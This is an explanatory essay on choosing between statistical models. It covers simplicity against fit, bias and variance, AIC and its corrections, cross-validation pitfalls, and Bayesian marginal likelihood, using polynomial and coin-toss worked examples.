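# Choosing between rival models by simplicity or by predictive fit

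## What is being chosen, and why can the best fit be the wrong choice?

Model selection is the branch of statistics that deals with choosing between rival mathematical descriptions, or models, of the same data. The choice is hard because people want a model that is simple and fits the data closely, but simple models usually fit less closely than flexible ones. Scientists have preferred simple theories for centuries, a preference called Ockham's razor after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. Statisticians and philosophers still disagree about how much fit one should give up for simplicity, and about why one should give up any.

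*What is the Problem of Simplicity?* (Sober, 2002) introduces the problem with an experimenter who heats a sealed pot of gas to various temperatures, reads the pressure each time and plots the readings as points. The experimenter must then choose a curve to represent the general relation between temperature and pressure. Scientists will sometimes reject a very bumpy curve that passes through every point and accept a smoother one that misses by a little. Sober observes that if closeness to the points were all that mattered, they would always choose a curve that passes exactly through every point, and they would still have to pick one from the infinitely many that do.

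Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a version of the same problem. A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a text or an image, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations are the intermediate results that the layers produce for a particular input. Someone explaining what a trained network computes can often write several hypotheses, some short and some long, that reproduce its behaviour, and must then choose among them.

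### Models, noise and fit

In statistics, a model is a family of hypotheses with adjustable numbers called parameters, though engineers often call a neural network itself a model. All straight lines y = a + bx make up one model, with the parameters a and b. Giving a and b values picks out a single line, which is one hypothesis in the family. Choosing a curve for the gas in the pot therefore takes two steps, first choosing a family and then a member of it. Most of the dispute about simplicity concerns the choice of family.

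Noise is the part of each measurement that the inputs do not determine, such as the jitter of a pressure gauge. Statisticians usually assume that each response equals the value of some true curve at that input plus an independent random error with mean zero. We write s for the variance of that error, which is its average squared size.

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observed data. Fit is how closely a hypothesis matches the data used to build it. For curves, fit is usually measured by the residual sum of squares, which is the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the curve. The method of least squares chooses the parameter values that make this sum smallest. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the logarithm of a curve's likelihood is a constant minus the residual sum of squares divided by twice the variance of the noise, so the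 curve with the smallest sum also has the highest likelihood.

Predictive accuracy, unlike fit, is how close a model is expected to come to new data from the same source. A model overfits when it matches the noise in the available data and so predicts new data less accurately. It underfits when it is too rigid to follow a real pattern.

### Predicting, finding the true model, understanding

People who argue about simplicity often have different goals. A forecaster wants accurate predictions of new data and need not care how the model makes them. A scientist testing a theory may want the true model, meaning the family of models that contains the process that generated the data. Someone else may want to understand that process, which requires a description people can hold in mind and reason with, even if it is only roughly right.

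Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argues that researchers routinely confuse such goals. She divides statistical modelling into causal explanation, prediction, and compact description of the data, which differs slightly from the division above. Her main complaint still applies here, that many fields assume a model with high explanatory power must also predict well. She and a colleague, Koppius, searched 1,072 papers from two leading information systems journals and found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims, only seven of which had built or tested their predictions properly.

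Philosophers also distinguish truth from usefulness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* describes two readings of Ockham's razor. The first is that the simpler of two otherwise equal theories is more rational to believe. The second is that it is more rational to adopt as a working theory, which someone could do without believing it. The two readings need different defences. For example, ease of understanding is a good reason to work with a simple theory, but the entry on the razor in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that it does not show why simplicity should bear on whether the theory is true.

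### Three polynomials and 100 points

Suppose that an experimenter has 100 data points, each at a different input, and knows that the noise is normal with variance 1. She uses least squares to fit a straight line, a cubic (which adds terms in x² and x³) and a polynomial of degree nine.

| Model | Coefficients | Residual sum of squares | Average squared error per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 108 | 1.08 |
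| Cubic | 4 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Degree nine | 10 | 92 | 0.92 |

On fit alone she should choose degree nine, and the margin looks large. A difference of 8 in the residual sum of squares is a difference of 4 in the log-likelihood, so the data are about 55 times as probable under the best degree-nine curve as under the best cubic.

The degree-nine polynomial was certain to fit at least as well as the line and the cubic, whatever the data, because each smaller model is a special case of the larger ones. A straight line is a cubic whose last two coefficients are zero, and a cubic is a degree-nine polynomial whose last six coefficients are zero. Least squares selects the degree-nine curve with the smallest sum of squared residuals, and the best cubic is among the candidates, so the selected curve can't fit worse than that cubic. The two would tie only if the best values of all six extra coefficients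 were exactly zero, which practically never happens with noisy data.

The fit keeps improving past degree nine. A polynomial of degree 99 has 100 coefficients, enough to pass through all 100 points and reduce every residual to zero. Choosing among nested models by fit alone therefore always selects the largest, so the choice doesn't show which model is nearer the truth or will predict better.

### Bias, variance and the noise that a curve absorbs

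To see what the extra coefficients cost, imagine that the experimenter repeats the whole experiment many times at the same 100 inputs, with fresh noise each time, and fits the same model on every occasion. The fitted curves will differ from one another. Their average may also differ from the true curve. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, set out the standard decomposition of the error that such a procedure makes on new responses at those inputs:

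expected squared error = noise + squared bias + variance

Bias is the distance between the average fitted curve and the true one. Variance is the scatter of the individual fitted curves around their average. The noise term is s, and no choice of model removes it, since even the true curve misses each new response by that response's random error. If the true curve is a cubic, the straight line has a bias that averaging over more repetitions doesn't remove, which is called underfitting. The degree-nine polynomial has no bias in that case, but its fitted curves vary more from one repetition to the next.

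For least squares with p coefficients and n points, the variance averages sp/n per point. The n noise terms can be treated as a single arrow in n-dimensional space, with expected squared length ns, or s per dimension. The curves the model can produce, each represented by its values at the n inputs, fill a flat p-dimensional slice of that space, and least squares projects the data perpendicularly onto the slice. The part of the noise that lies within the slice, ps on average, ends up in the fitted curve, and dividing it among the n points gives sp/n. The rest, (n − p)s on average, stays in the residuals.

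If the model contains the true curve, the expected training error, meaning the average squared error on the data used for fitting, is s(1 − p/n). On fresh responses at the same inputs, the expected error is s(1 + p/n), because the new noise contributes s and the old noise that the fitted curve absorbed adds sp/n. With s = 1, n = 100 and p = 10, the expected training error is 0.9 and the expected fresh error is 1.1. The true curve would average 1.0 on both sets of data, so the fitted polynomial does better than the truth by 0.1 on the old data and worse by 0.1 on the new, in both cases because it absorbed the old noise.

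The gap between the two errors is 2sp/n, here 0.2, even if the model cannot match the true curve, because the squared bias raises both errors equally. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, give a general version, which they attribute to the statistician Bradley Efron. For any fitting method, the expected gap is 2/n times the sum, over the n points, of the covariance between each fitted value and the response at the same input, which measures how strongly the two vary together. In this sense, a procedure is more complex when each observation has more influence on its own prediction.

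When the smaller model already contains the truth, each extra coefficient lowers the residual sum of squares by s on average, because it fits noise. In the table, going from the cubic to degree nine adds six coefficients and produces a drop of 8. Six useless coefficients would produce a drop of about 6 on average, and a drop of 8 or more in about 24 percent of cases. Going from the line to the cubic also produces a drop of 8, but adds only two coefficients. Two useless coefficients would produce a drop of about 2 on average, and a drop of 8 or more in under 2 percent of cases. The drop of 8 is therefore decent evidence for a bend in the curve when going from the line to the cubic, but hardly evidence of anything when going from the cubic to degree nine.

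None of this shows that the cubic is true, but it could predict better than the true model even if it is false. Suppose the real curve has degree nine but the six higher terms contribute very little. Leaving them out adds some squared bias and reduces variance by 6s/n, which is 0.06 here. If the added squared bias is below 0.06, the cubic will predict better than the degree-nine polynomial. Shmueli makes the same point more generally, that a modeller who wants to represent the underlying theory accurately tries to minimise bias, whereas one who wants to predict minimises bias and variance together and will sometimes accept a "wrong" model to do it. With 1,000 data points, however, the reduction in variance is only 0.006, and the degree-nine model may well predict better.

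The formula s(1 + p/n) gives the expected error for new responses at the old inputs, as if the experimenter reheated the pot to exactly the same temperatures. Usually the inputs are new too. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that for least squares the expected error at new inputs from the same source is never lower than at the old ones. The size of the difference depends on how the inputs vary. For normally distributed inputs and a correct model with p coefficients, Patil and colleagues give an expected error of s(1 + p/(n − p − 1)). With 10 coefficients and 100 points, the error is 1.11s at new inputs and 1.10s at the old ones. With 90 coefficients, it is 11s at new inputs and 1.9s at the old ones, so the first formula greatly understates the error at new inputs when there are nearly as many coefficients as points.

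Statisticians cannot know a model's error on unseen data, so they estimate it. For example, they use the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty for each parameter, or cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from fitting.

### Two views of what simplicity is for

The polynomials give a reason to distrust the best fit, but that reason involves only noise, coefficients and sample size. Some philosophers think simplicity counts in its own right. Richard Swinburne, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that the simplest hypothesis is, other things being equal, the most likely to be true, and that this is a basic principle which rests on no further evidence. Sober considers it possible that simplicity is valuable for its own sake, but also that it has no bearing on plausibility at all.

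The rival view is that simplicity counts only as a guard against overfitting. Forster and Sober (1994) argue from this side in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, using Akaike's result to argue that data can support a choice of curve through an estimate of how accurately it will predict. On this view, the case for the cubic over the degree-nine polynomial weakens as data accumulate, because its advantage in variance shrinks to zero. The view also makes it easy to accept the conclusion of *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) that more complex models are sometimes essential for scientific progress. The two views disagree most plainly where overfitting is no longer a threat. If two models fit equally well and will continue to predict equally well however much data arrive, Swinburne still has a reason to believe the simpler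 one, while someone who values simplicity only as a guard against overfitting does not.

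## How can accuracy on unseen data be estimated?

The most direct way to measure a model's predictive accuracy is to collect new data after fitting it and see how far off its predictions are. New data may be expensive or impossible to get, so people often want to use the data they already have. The training error, which is the model's error on the data used to fit it, is too low an estimate because, as Efron puts it in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* (1986), the data have been used twice, once to fit the model and once to evaluate it. Statisticians can estimate the shortfall and add it to the training error, or hold out some of the data during fitting and test the model on that part.

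### From squared error to AIC

For least squares, the correction is the gap derived earlier, 2sp/n, where p is the number of coefficients, n the number of points and s the noise variance. Adding it to the training error gives an estimate called Mallows's Cp. With s = 1 and n = 100, the cubic has the lowest estimated error of the three polynomials, at 1.00 + 0.08 = 1.08. The estimate is 1.08 + 0.04 = 1.12 for the straight line and 0.92 + 0.20 = 1.12 for degree nine.

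This version needs a value for the noise variance and applies only to squared error. In 1973 Hirotugu Akaike published a correction for any model fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. *The Akaike information criterion* (Cavanaugh and Neath, 2019) gives the derivation.

Akaike wanted to estimate the average log-likelihood that a hypothesis fitted to one sample would have on a second sample of the same size from the same source. The higher this average is, the closer the fitted hypothesis comes on average to the true distribution. The log-likelihood on the first sample is too high an estimate. To find out by how much, we can assume that the model has k parameters and contains the true distribution, and then compare the fitted parameter values with the true ones on each sample.

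The fitted values have a higher likelihood on the old data than the true values do, because fitting maximizes the likelihood. The log-likelihood is roughly quadratic near its peak, so the drop from the fitted values to the true ones depends on the squared distance between them. In large samples, twice that drop follows a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of k squared independent standard normal variables. Its mean is k, so the log-likelihood is higher at the fitted values by k/2 on average.

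On new data the true values do better on average. The expected log-likelihood peaks at the true values, its bowl has nearly the same curvature, and the distance between the two sets of values hasn't changed, so the fitted values now lose by k/2. Together the two halves make a gap of k, or one unit of log-likelihood per parameter. Akaike's criterion subtracts that gap and multiplies the result by minus two:

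AIC = −2 × (maximised log-likelihood) + 2k

Lower scores are better. The multiplication changes nothing about the ranking.

The two halves match the results for the degree-nine polynomial, whose average squared error was 0.1 lower than the true curve's on the old data and 0.1 higher on fresh responses. Over 100 points, each difference adds up to 10, or one for each of the polynomial's ten coefficients.

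### What the derivation assumes

The argument holds only if the sample is large compared with the number of parameters, the new data come from the same source as the old, and the model is regular. Regular means roughly that the estimates approach a single set of values, away from any boundary, and scatter around it in a normal distribution. A model in which many different parameter values give the same predictions isn't regular.

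The assumption that the model contains the truth seems the most damaging, since a list of candidates normally includes some that are too simple. In 1976 the statistician Kei Takeuchi derived a penalty that doesn't need this assumption. It replaces k with a quantity estimated from the data, but that estimate can be very noisy. Cavanaugh and Neath argue that Takeuchi's penalty often makes little practical difference, because a model that is much too simple fits so badly that an error in its penalty hardly matters. Even when the true process is too complicated for any candidate to contain, the model with the lowest AIC will, in large samples and under suitable conditions, predict about as well as the best candidate.

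The requirement of a large sample causes more trouble in practice. When k approaches half of n, the penalty 2k is far too small, and AIC may go on falling as the analyst adds parameters. For regression with normal noise, statisticians have worked out the exact correction for models that contain the truth. The corrected score, AICc, is

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

With 100 data points and 50 parameters, the extra term in AICc is 104, which more than doubles the ordinary penalty of 100. With 5 parameters, the extra term is 0.6. Cavanaugh and Neath suggest using AICc routinely wherever someone has derived it.

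### Scores for the three polynomials

Experimenters seldom know the variance of their noise, so suppose our experimenter now has to estimate it. The variance then also counts as a parameter, so k is 3 for the straight line, 5 for the cubic and 11 for degree nine. With normal noise, −2 times the maximised log-likelihood equals n ln(RSS/n) plus a constant, where RSS is the residual sum of squares and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant is the same for all three models, so she can drop it.

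| Model | k | n ln(RSS/n) | 2k | AIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 | 7.7 | 6 | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| Cubic | 5 | 0.0 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Degree nine | 11 | −8.3 | 22 | 13.7 | 16.7 |

She should choose the cubic if she uses AIC. The line and the degree-nine polynomial tie with worse scores, because the line fits too poorly and the polynomial is penalised for six more coefficients than the cubic without improving the fit enough. With the small-sample correction, the line scores better than the degree-nine polynomial.

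Only the differences between AIC scores are meaningful. A common rule of thumb is to keep any model within 2 units of the lowest score as a candidate, and in a widely used table of guidelines, a model 4 to 7 units above the lowest score has "considerably less" support. The line and the degree-nine polynomial each score 3.7 units above the cubic, just below that range. This is some reason to prefer the cubic, but another experiment of the same size could easily reverse its lead.

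AIC can compare models that aren't nested, and even models that assume different kinds of noise, if the analyst keeps all the constants in the likelihoods. All the scores must come from the same response data, so the scores of a model of pressure and a model of the logarithm of pressure aren't comparable. Every candidate may be poor, so the analyst still has to check whether the residuals of the lowest-scoring model look like noise.

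### Holding data back

Cross-validation scores models on data not used to fit them, so it needs no formula for the gap between accuracy on the fitted data and accuracy on unseen data. The simplest form, hold-out, fits each model to one part of the data and scores it on the rest. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, traces sample splitting back to work by Larson in 1931. A single split wastes data, though, and the result depends on which points fall in which part.

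K-fold cross-validation holds out each data point exactly once. To compare her three polynomials with ten folds, the experimenter randomly divides the 100 points into ten groups of ten. She sets the first group aside, fits each polynomial to the other 90 points, and records its squared error on each of the ten held-out points. She repeats this for each of the other groups, which gives her 100 squared errors per polynomial, each from a curve fitted without the point being predicted. She averages each polynomial's errors, chooses the polynomial with the lowest average, and fits it again to all 100 points.

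Cross-validation requires only a way to fit a model and a way to score its predictions, so it works for procedures with no likelihood and no obvious number of parameters. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) describes its appeal as close to universal for this reason. Cross-validation also estimates the error at new inputs, whereas AIC and Mallows's Cp estimate the error for new responses at the original inputs.

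She scores curves fitted to 90 points, but her final curve is fitted to 100, so the estimate is slightly pessimistic. For a correct model with ten coefficients and normally distributed inputs, the formula given earlier gives an expected error of 1.11s with 100 points, 1.13s with 90 and 1.26s with 50. Ten folds therefore overstate the error only slightly here, but two folds, which would leave 50 points for each fit, would overstate it much more.

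Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme case, in which each fold is a single point, so she would fit every model 100 times, each time to 99 points. For least squares, she can get the same answer from one fit of each model to all 100 points. The error at an omitted point equals its ordinary residual divided by one minus its leverage, where leverage is how far the fitted value at that point moves when the response there moves by one unit. A flexible curve follows each point closely, so its leverages are high and the correction to its residuals is larger. The leverages add up to p, so their average is p/n.

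Replacing every leverage with that average gives generalised cross-validation, which scores a model by dividing its training error by (1 − p/n)². The score is 1.08/0.98² = 1.125 for the line, 1.00/0.96² = 1.085 for the cubic and 0.92/0.90² = 1.136 for degree nine. The cubic again has the lowest score, and all three are close to the 1.12, 1.08 and 1.12 from Mallows's Cp.

### When two scores are close

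The cubic beats the straight line by 0.04, which may be less than the uncertainty in the scores. A popular way to handle such cases is the one-standard-error rule. The analyst finds the model with the lowest cross-validated error, estimates the standard error of that score, and chooses the simplest model whose score is within one standard error of the lowest.

With normal noise of variance about 1, individual squared errors have a standard deviation of about 1.5, so the average of 100 of them has a standard error of about 0.15. All three polynomials score below 1.085 + 0.15, or about 1.24. Under the rule, the experimenter therefore chooses the straight line, even though the drop of 8 in the residual sum of squares was decent evidence of a bend.

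The figure of 0.15 is the wrong one for comparing the models. Both are tested on the same noisy points, so most of the noise cancels when she subtracts one model's squared errors from the other's. Calculated from the residual sums of squares, the standard error of the difference between the line and the cubic is about 0.06, much smaller than 0.15 but still larger than the gap of 0.04. On these data, cross-validation cannot firmly establish which of the two predicts better, so her choice depends on whether she would rather risk adding an unnecessary bend or risk missing a real one.

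Cross-validation often favours models slightly more flexible than necessary, and Lei treats the one-standard-error rule as a heuristic correction for this. Such models may predict nearly as well as the best one but be harder to interpret. His more rigorous alternative uses intervals for the differences in error between models, rather than a separate interval for each model, to build a confidence set of all models whose error is statistically indistinguishable from the lowest. The analyst can then choose the simplest model in the set. Lei shows that in classical problems, such as choosing the variables in a linear regression, this procedure can find the correct model with a probability that approaches one as data accumulate, which ordinary K-fold cross-validation does not achieve.

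### Leave-one-out and AIC in large samples

AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation come from quite different ideas but measure nearly the same thing. In *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*, Stone (1977) left out each point in turn, fitted the model to the rest, and summed the logarithms of the probability densities the fitted models gave to the omitted points. If the model contains the true distribution, this sum approaches AIC divided by minus two, which is the maximised log-likelihood minus the number of fitted parameters.

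Removing one point shifts the fitted parameters by order 1/n, away from the values that suited that point. The shift lowers the point's log density by about k/n on average, so the losses over n points add up to about k. Stone assumed that the model is true only in the last step of this calculation. Without that assumption, the loss is a more complicated quantity that depends on how the model is wrong. Leave-one-out includes that quantity automatically, which is an advantage over AIC when the model is badly misspecified.

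Stone ended his paper by showing how often both methods select too large a model. Suppose the smaller of two nested models is true and the larger has d extra parameters. In large samples, twice the gain in log-likelihood from the extra parameters follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, and both methods choose the larger model if this doubled gain exceeds 2d. The probability of that is about 16 percent for one superfluous parameter and about 6 percent for the six that a degree-nine polynomial adds to a cubic.

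Those odds apply when only two models compete. If the true curve is a cubic and the experimenter tries every degree from three to nine, the chance that some polynomial with unnecessary terms beats the cubic is about 27 percent. None of these probabilities depends on the number of data points, so collecting more data would not make the mistake rarer.

Shao (1993), in *Linear Model Selection by Cross-validation*, showed that for linear models, the probability that leave-one-out cross-validation selects the model with the best predictive ability does not approach one as the sample grows. In this setting, the best model is the smallest one that contains the true model. Yang (2007), in *Consistency of Cross Validation*, notes that generalised cross-validation and AIC have the same problem.

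Shao's remedy is to hold back nearly all the data for validation and fit the models to the small remainder. As the sample grows, the fitting set must grow without limit, but its share of the sample must shrink to zero. With 10,000 points, for example, one might fit the models to 1,000 and validate them on 9,000.

A rough calculation shows why it helps to validate on many more points than are used for fitting. Suppose a model with one superfluous coefficient is fitted to m points and validated on v others, and let s be the variance of the noise in the data. The coefficient raises the expected error by about s/m, while the random error in the comparison with the correct model is about 2s divided by the square root of mv. The ratio of the extra error to the random error is therefore half the square root of v/m. With equal parts the ratio is 0.5, however large the sample. With a validation part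 nine times as large as the fitting part it is 1.5, and with one 99 times as large it is about 5. The extra error can be detected reliably only if v/m keeps growing.

Whether this matters depends on the goal. A superfluous coefficient adds only s/n to the expected error, or 0.01 for the experimenter with 100 points, so a forecaster can usually ignore it, but a scientist who wants to know which terms belong in the equation cannot. Fitting to a small part of the data also makes real but weak effects harder to detect. Arlot and Celisse call these two goals estimation and identification, and report Yang's proof that, in regression, no selection procedure can fully achieve both. A procedure that is certain to find a true model in the long run cannot also have the best possible guarantee on worst-case prediction error. An earlier paper, Shao's *An Asymptotic Theory for Linear Model Selection* (1997),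 sorts the standard criteria into three classes by their behaviour in large samples. One of these classes works when the candidates include a correct model of fixed size.

Lei describes a newer variant, rolling validation, that can find the correct model without excluding most of the data from fitting. The analyst takes the observations one at a time, predicts each from a model fitted only to the earlier ones, and adds up the errors. The method's success is unexpected because it closely resembles leave-one-out. One explanation is that the early predictions come from models fitted to small samples, where an unnecessary coefficient increases the error more. After t observations, the coefficient adds about s/t to the expected error of the next prediction, which totals roughly s ln n over the whole sample. Leave-one-out fits the model to n − 1 points for each of its n predictions, so the total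 extra error stays near s.

### What cross-validation estimates

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) prove in *Cross-validation* that, for least squares, a model's cross-validated error is better understood as an estimate of the average error of all the curves that the same procedure would produce from other samples of the same size, rather than the error of the particular curve that was fitted. Plutowski, Sakata and White had already shown in *Cross-Validation Estimates IMSE* that two common cross-validation methods give unbiased estimates of an error averaged over training sets.

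In their proof, Bates and colleagues assume a correct linear model with normal noise of constant variance. The true error of the fitted curve depends only on its coefficients, while the cross-validation score depends only on the residuals. This is because adding any curve from the model to the responses changes the full fit and every partial fit by that same curve, so the prediction errors stay the same. In such a model, the fitted coefficients and the residuals are independent given the inputs, so the score contains no information about whether this particular curve is more or less accurate than usual.

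If the degree-nine polynomial contains the true curve, its error on fresh responses at the same inputs averages 1.10, with a standard deviation of about 0.045 across experiments. An experimenter whose curve happened to have an error of 1.05 couldn't learn from cross-validation that it was better than average. According to Bates and colleagues, she could estimate her curve's error just as well by cross-validating a different set of responses measured at the same inputs.

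The same result applies to Mallows's Cp, the bootstrap (which refits a model to samples redrawn from the data) and a single split followed by refitting on all the data. The result makes little difference when the sample is large and the number of coefficients stays fixed, because the error of the particular curve and the average error then differ by less than cross-validation can detect. It matters more when the number of coefficients grows with the sample. The average is arguably the better target for choosing between methods, but someone about to use a particular fitted model would prefer to know that model's error.

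Bates and colleagues also found that the usual confidence intervals around a cross-validated error can be much too narrow. They simulated 90 observations with 1,000 input variables, only four of which affected the outcome, and fitted a classifier with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. The standard 90 percent intervals missed the true error 31 percent of the time, rather than the intended 10 percent. The usual formula treats the errors at different points as independent, but they are correlated because each point helps to fit the models that predict the others. In this example the formula understated the variance by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

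Bengio and Grandvalet proved earlier that a single run of cross-validation cannot give an unbiased estimate of that variance. Bates and colleagues instead repeat cross-validation within many subsets of the data to estimate how far off its result tends to be. In their experiments, the resulting intervals came close to the intended coverage in many cases where the usual intervals did not. They note that choosing between two models is in some respects easier than estimating the error of either, so the poor coverage of the usual intervals need not mean that model choices are equally unreliable.

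Much of the recent theory that Lei reviews concerns when cross-validation can work for methods too complicated to analyse directly. The central condition is stability, which means that replacing or removing a single observation changes the fitted model little. If the models fitted without one fold resemble the model fitted to all the data, their errors are informative about its error. Bousquet and Elisseeff showed in 2002 that stability is enough to guarantee a good estimate of the error, without any measure of the model's complexity. Later work used stability to prove that cross-validated scores are approximately normally distributed in large samples, which is the basis for the confidence sets described above. Stability may fail in small samples with very many variables, such as the simulation with 90 observations, so these guarantees might not extend to them.

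### Dependent data, leakage and a change of population

The theory so far assumes that the held-back points are independent of the ones used for fitting. Suppose instead that the pressure gauge drifts slowly during the experiment, so that readings taken a few minutes apart share nearly the same error. If the experimenter assigns her readings to folds at random, most of the held-back readings will be close in time to readings used for fitting. A flexible curve that follows the drift will predict them well, and cross-validation will give it a good score. When she repeats the experiment on another day, the drift will be different and the curve will predict badly.

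The remedy is to use blocked folds, in which readings that share errors stay together. She could hold back a whole day's readings at a time or, within one day, a continuous stretch with a gap on either side. A hospital with several scans of each patient would keep all of one patient's scans in the same fold. Someone forecasting would fit to earlier data and validate on later data. Blocked folds usually give worse scores than random ones, but those scores are closer to the true accuracy when the goal is to predict a new day or a new patient.

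Leakage occurs when information about the held-back responses gets into the fitting indirectly. A common mistake is to choose the input variables before making the folds. In a study of 50 patients with a numerical outcome and 5,000 measurements unrelated to it, the measurement most strongly correlated with the outcome will typically have a correlation of about 0.5 with it by chance alone. If an analyst picks the twenty strongest using all 50 patients before cross-validating a model built on them, the model will appear to predict well, because the measurements were chosen partly for how well they matched the outcomes of the patients in each held-back fold. Avoiding this requires repeating the selection in every round, using only the patients in the fitting set. The same goes for any other step that uses the outcomes.

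A change of population is harder to correct for, because every fold comes from the data in hand, so cross-validation estimates the error on more data of the same kind. If the experimenter heated the pot only to 100 degrees, no way of dividing her readings will test the curves at 200, where a degree-nine polynomial may be very inaccurate. AIC has the same limitation. She can get some warning by holding back the hottest readings and fitting to the cooler ones, much as a medical researcher with data from ten hospitals can hold back one hospital at a time. If the new population differs from the old in a way that none of the existing data reflect, she will have to collect some data from the new one.

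### Choosing the best of many

The last failure can happen even if the data are independent and nothing leaks. A validation score is an unbiased estimate of a model's error if the analyst picked that model in advance. If the analyst compares many models and keeps the one with the best score, that score is biased, because it probably reflects luck as well as accuracy.

If 100 classifiers guess at random between two classes, and each is scored on its own 100 coin-flip outcomes, each has a true accuracy of 50 percent and a score with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent normal scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best classifier will score about 62 to 63 percent, though its expected accuracy on new outcomes is still 50 percent. The chance that at least one of the 100 scores 60 percent or higher is about 94 percent, compared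 with under 3 percent for a single classifier chosen in advance.

The winner's advantage from luck grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks with the amount of validation data. With 1,000 useless classifiers instead of 100, the best would score about 66 percent. With 100 classifiers and 10,000 outcomes each, it would score only about 51 percent. Real candidates are often variations on one another and make many of the same mistakes, so their scores rise and fall together and the advantage is smaller than in this example.

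Luck can also change which model wins. If a classifier with a true accuracy of 60 percent were compared with 99 useless ones on 100 outcomes each, it would come first only about one time in three, because the luckiest of the others would usually match or beat it. On 1,000 outcomes each, it would nearly always win.

AIC has the same weakness, because its penalty of two per parameter is right for a model chosen in advance. Suppose that an analyst has 50 uncorrelated input variables, none with any effect on the response, and looks for the subset with the lowest AIC. Each variable has about a 16 percent chance of being selected, so on average about eight will be. If the noise variance is known, the selected model's AIC will be about 13 units lower than that of the model with no variables, but the selected model will predict new data worse. Arlot and Celisse explain that corrections of this kind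 fail when the number of candidate models grows exponentially with the sample size, as it does when there are as many variables as observations and every subset is a candidate. The penalty then has to be considerably larger.

Nested cross-validation is one way to get a score that the search hasn't inflated. (Bates and colleagues use the same name for their method of computing intervals, which solves a different problem.) The analyst divides 100 points into five outer folds of 20 and sets one aside. She carries out the whole search on the remaining 80 points, cross-validating every candidate within them, and refits the winner to all 80. She then scores it on the 20 points set aside. She does this for each outer fold and averages the five scores. With useless classifiers, the average would be close to 50 percent, because no winner is scored on points used to choose it.

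That average describes the search as a whole, since the five rounds may well select five different models. To get a single model, the analyst runs the search once more on all the data. The nested score indicates roughly how well a model chosen this way should predict, but it doesn't prevent the search from choosing a poor one. More validation data or fewer candidates would make that less likely.

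Nested cross-validation covers only the choices that the analyst has written into the procedure. If she looks at the nested score and then tries a new kind of model, the score doesn't account for that choice. A final test set protects against this, provided that nobody looks at it until every choice is settled and she uses it only once, on one model. If she adjusts the model because the result is disappointing, the test set becomes another validation set, and she needs new data for an unbiased score.

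## Do Bayesian and coding methods penalise complexity by themselves?

An analyst who uses AIC finds each model's best fit and then adds a penalty for the number of parameters. Bayesian statisticians compare models by their marginal likelihood, which needs no separate penalty because a flexible model usually scores worse on it than a rigid one that fits about equally well. Information theorists arrived at nearly the same method by asking how briefly a model lets them describe the data. Both methods require choices that affect the answer, and both can disagree with AIC.

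Bayesians use probabilities to express degrees of belief. A prior distribution describes what someone believes about a parameter before seeing the data, and the posterior distribution describes what they should believe afterwards. The marginal likelihood of a model is its likelihood averaged over its parameter values, weighted by their prior probability:

P(data | model) = ∫ P(data | θ) p(θ) dθ

Here θ stands for the parameters and p(θ) for their prior density. The Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods. If the two models are considered equally probable before seeing the data, the odds between them afterwards should equal the Bayes factor.

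### Sixty heads in 100 tosses

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. In one model, the coin is fair and there are no adjustable parameters, while in the other, the probability of heads (the bias) can be anything from 0 to 1. The best-fitting bias is 0.6, which makes the data 7.5 times as probable as a fair coin does. As with the polynomials, the flexible model was certain to fit at least as well.

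To get the marginal likelihood of the biased-coin model, we need a prior for the bias. If that prior is uniform from 0 to 1, every number of heads from 0 to 100 is equally probable, so 60 heads has probability 1/101, or 0.0099. A fair coin gives 60 heads with probability 0.0108. The data therefore favour the fair coin by about 1.1 to 1.

The biased-coin model loses its lead because it spreads its probability over many results that did not occur. A fair coin gives between 40 and 60 heads about 96 percent of the time. The biased-coin model assigns that range a probability of only 21 percent and assigns the rest to results that a fair coin would hardly ever produce. It does better when such a result occurs, and would lead by 1.4 to 1 with 61 heads and by about 11 to 1 with 65.

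MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, splits the marginal likelihood into two parts:

marginal likelihood ≈ best-fit likelihood × Occam factor

For one parameter with a uniform prior, the Occam factor is the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior, which is roughly the share of the model's possibilities that remain plausible given the data. After 100 tosses, the posterior for the bias has an effective width of about 0.12, compared with 1 for the prior. Multiplying the 7.5 by 0.12 gives about 0.9, which is the 1.1 to 1 in favour of the fair coin.

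The factor can be far more severe. MacKay compares two rules that both reproduce the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11 exactly. One is "add 4". The other computes each number from the previous one, x, as −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11. He gives both kinds of rule equal prior probability. For the first kind, he lets the starting number and the added number be any integers from −50 to 50, so the observed sequence has a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The second kind produces the sequence only if three fractions take particular values. With similar ranges for their numerators and denominators, the probability falls to 2.5 in a trillion. Since the prior probabilities are equal, the simpler rule ends up favoured by about forty million to one because of the data alone.

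Jefferys and Berger applied the same reasoning to real theories in their 1991 analysis of the irregularities in Mercury's orbit, which Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) cite in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*. An undiscovered planet or a modified law of gravity could have explained many different orbits, whereas general relativity could explain few besides the one astronomers observed. General relativity therefore had a much higher marginal likelihood.

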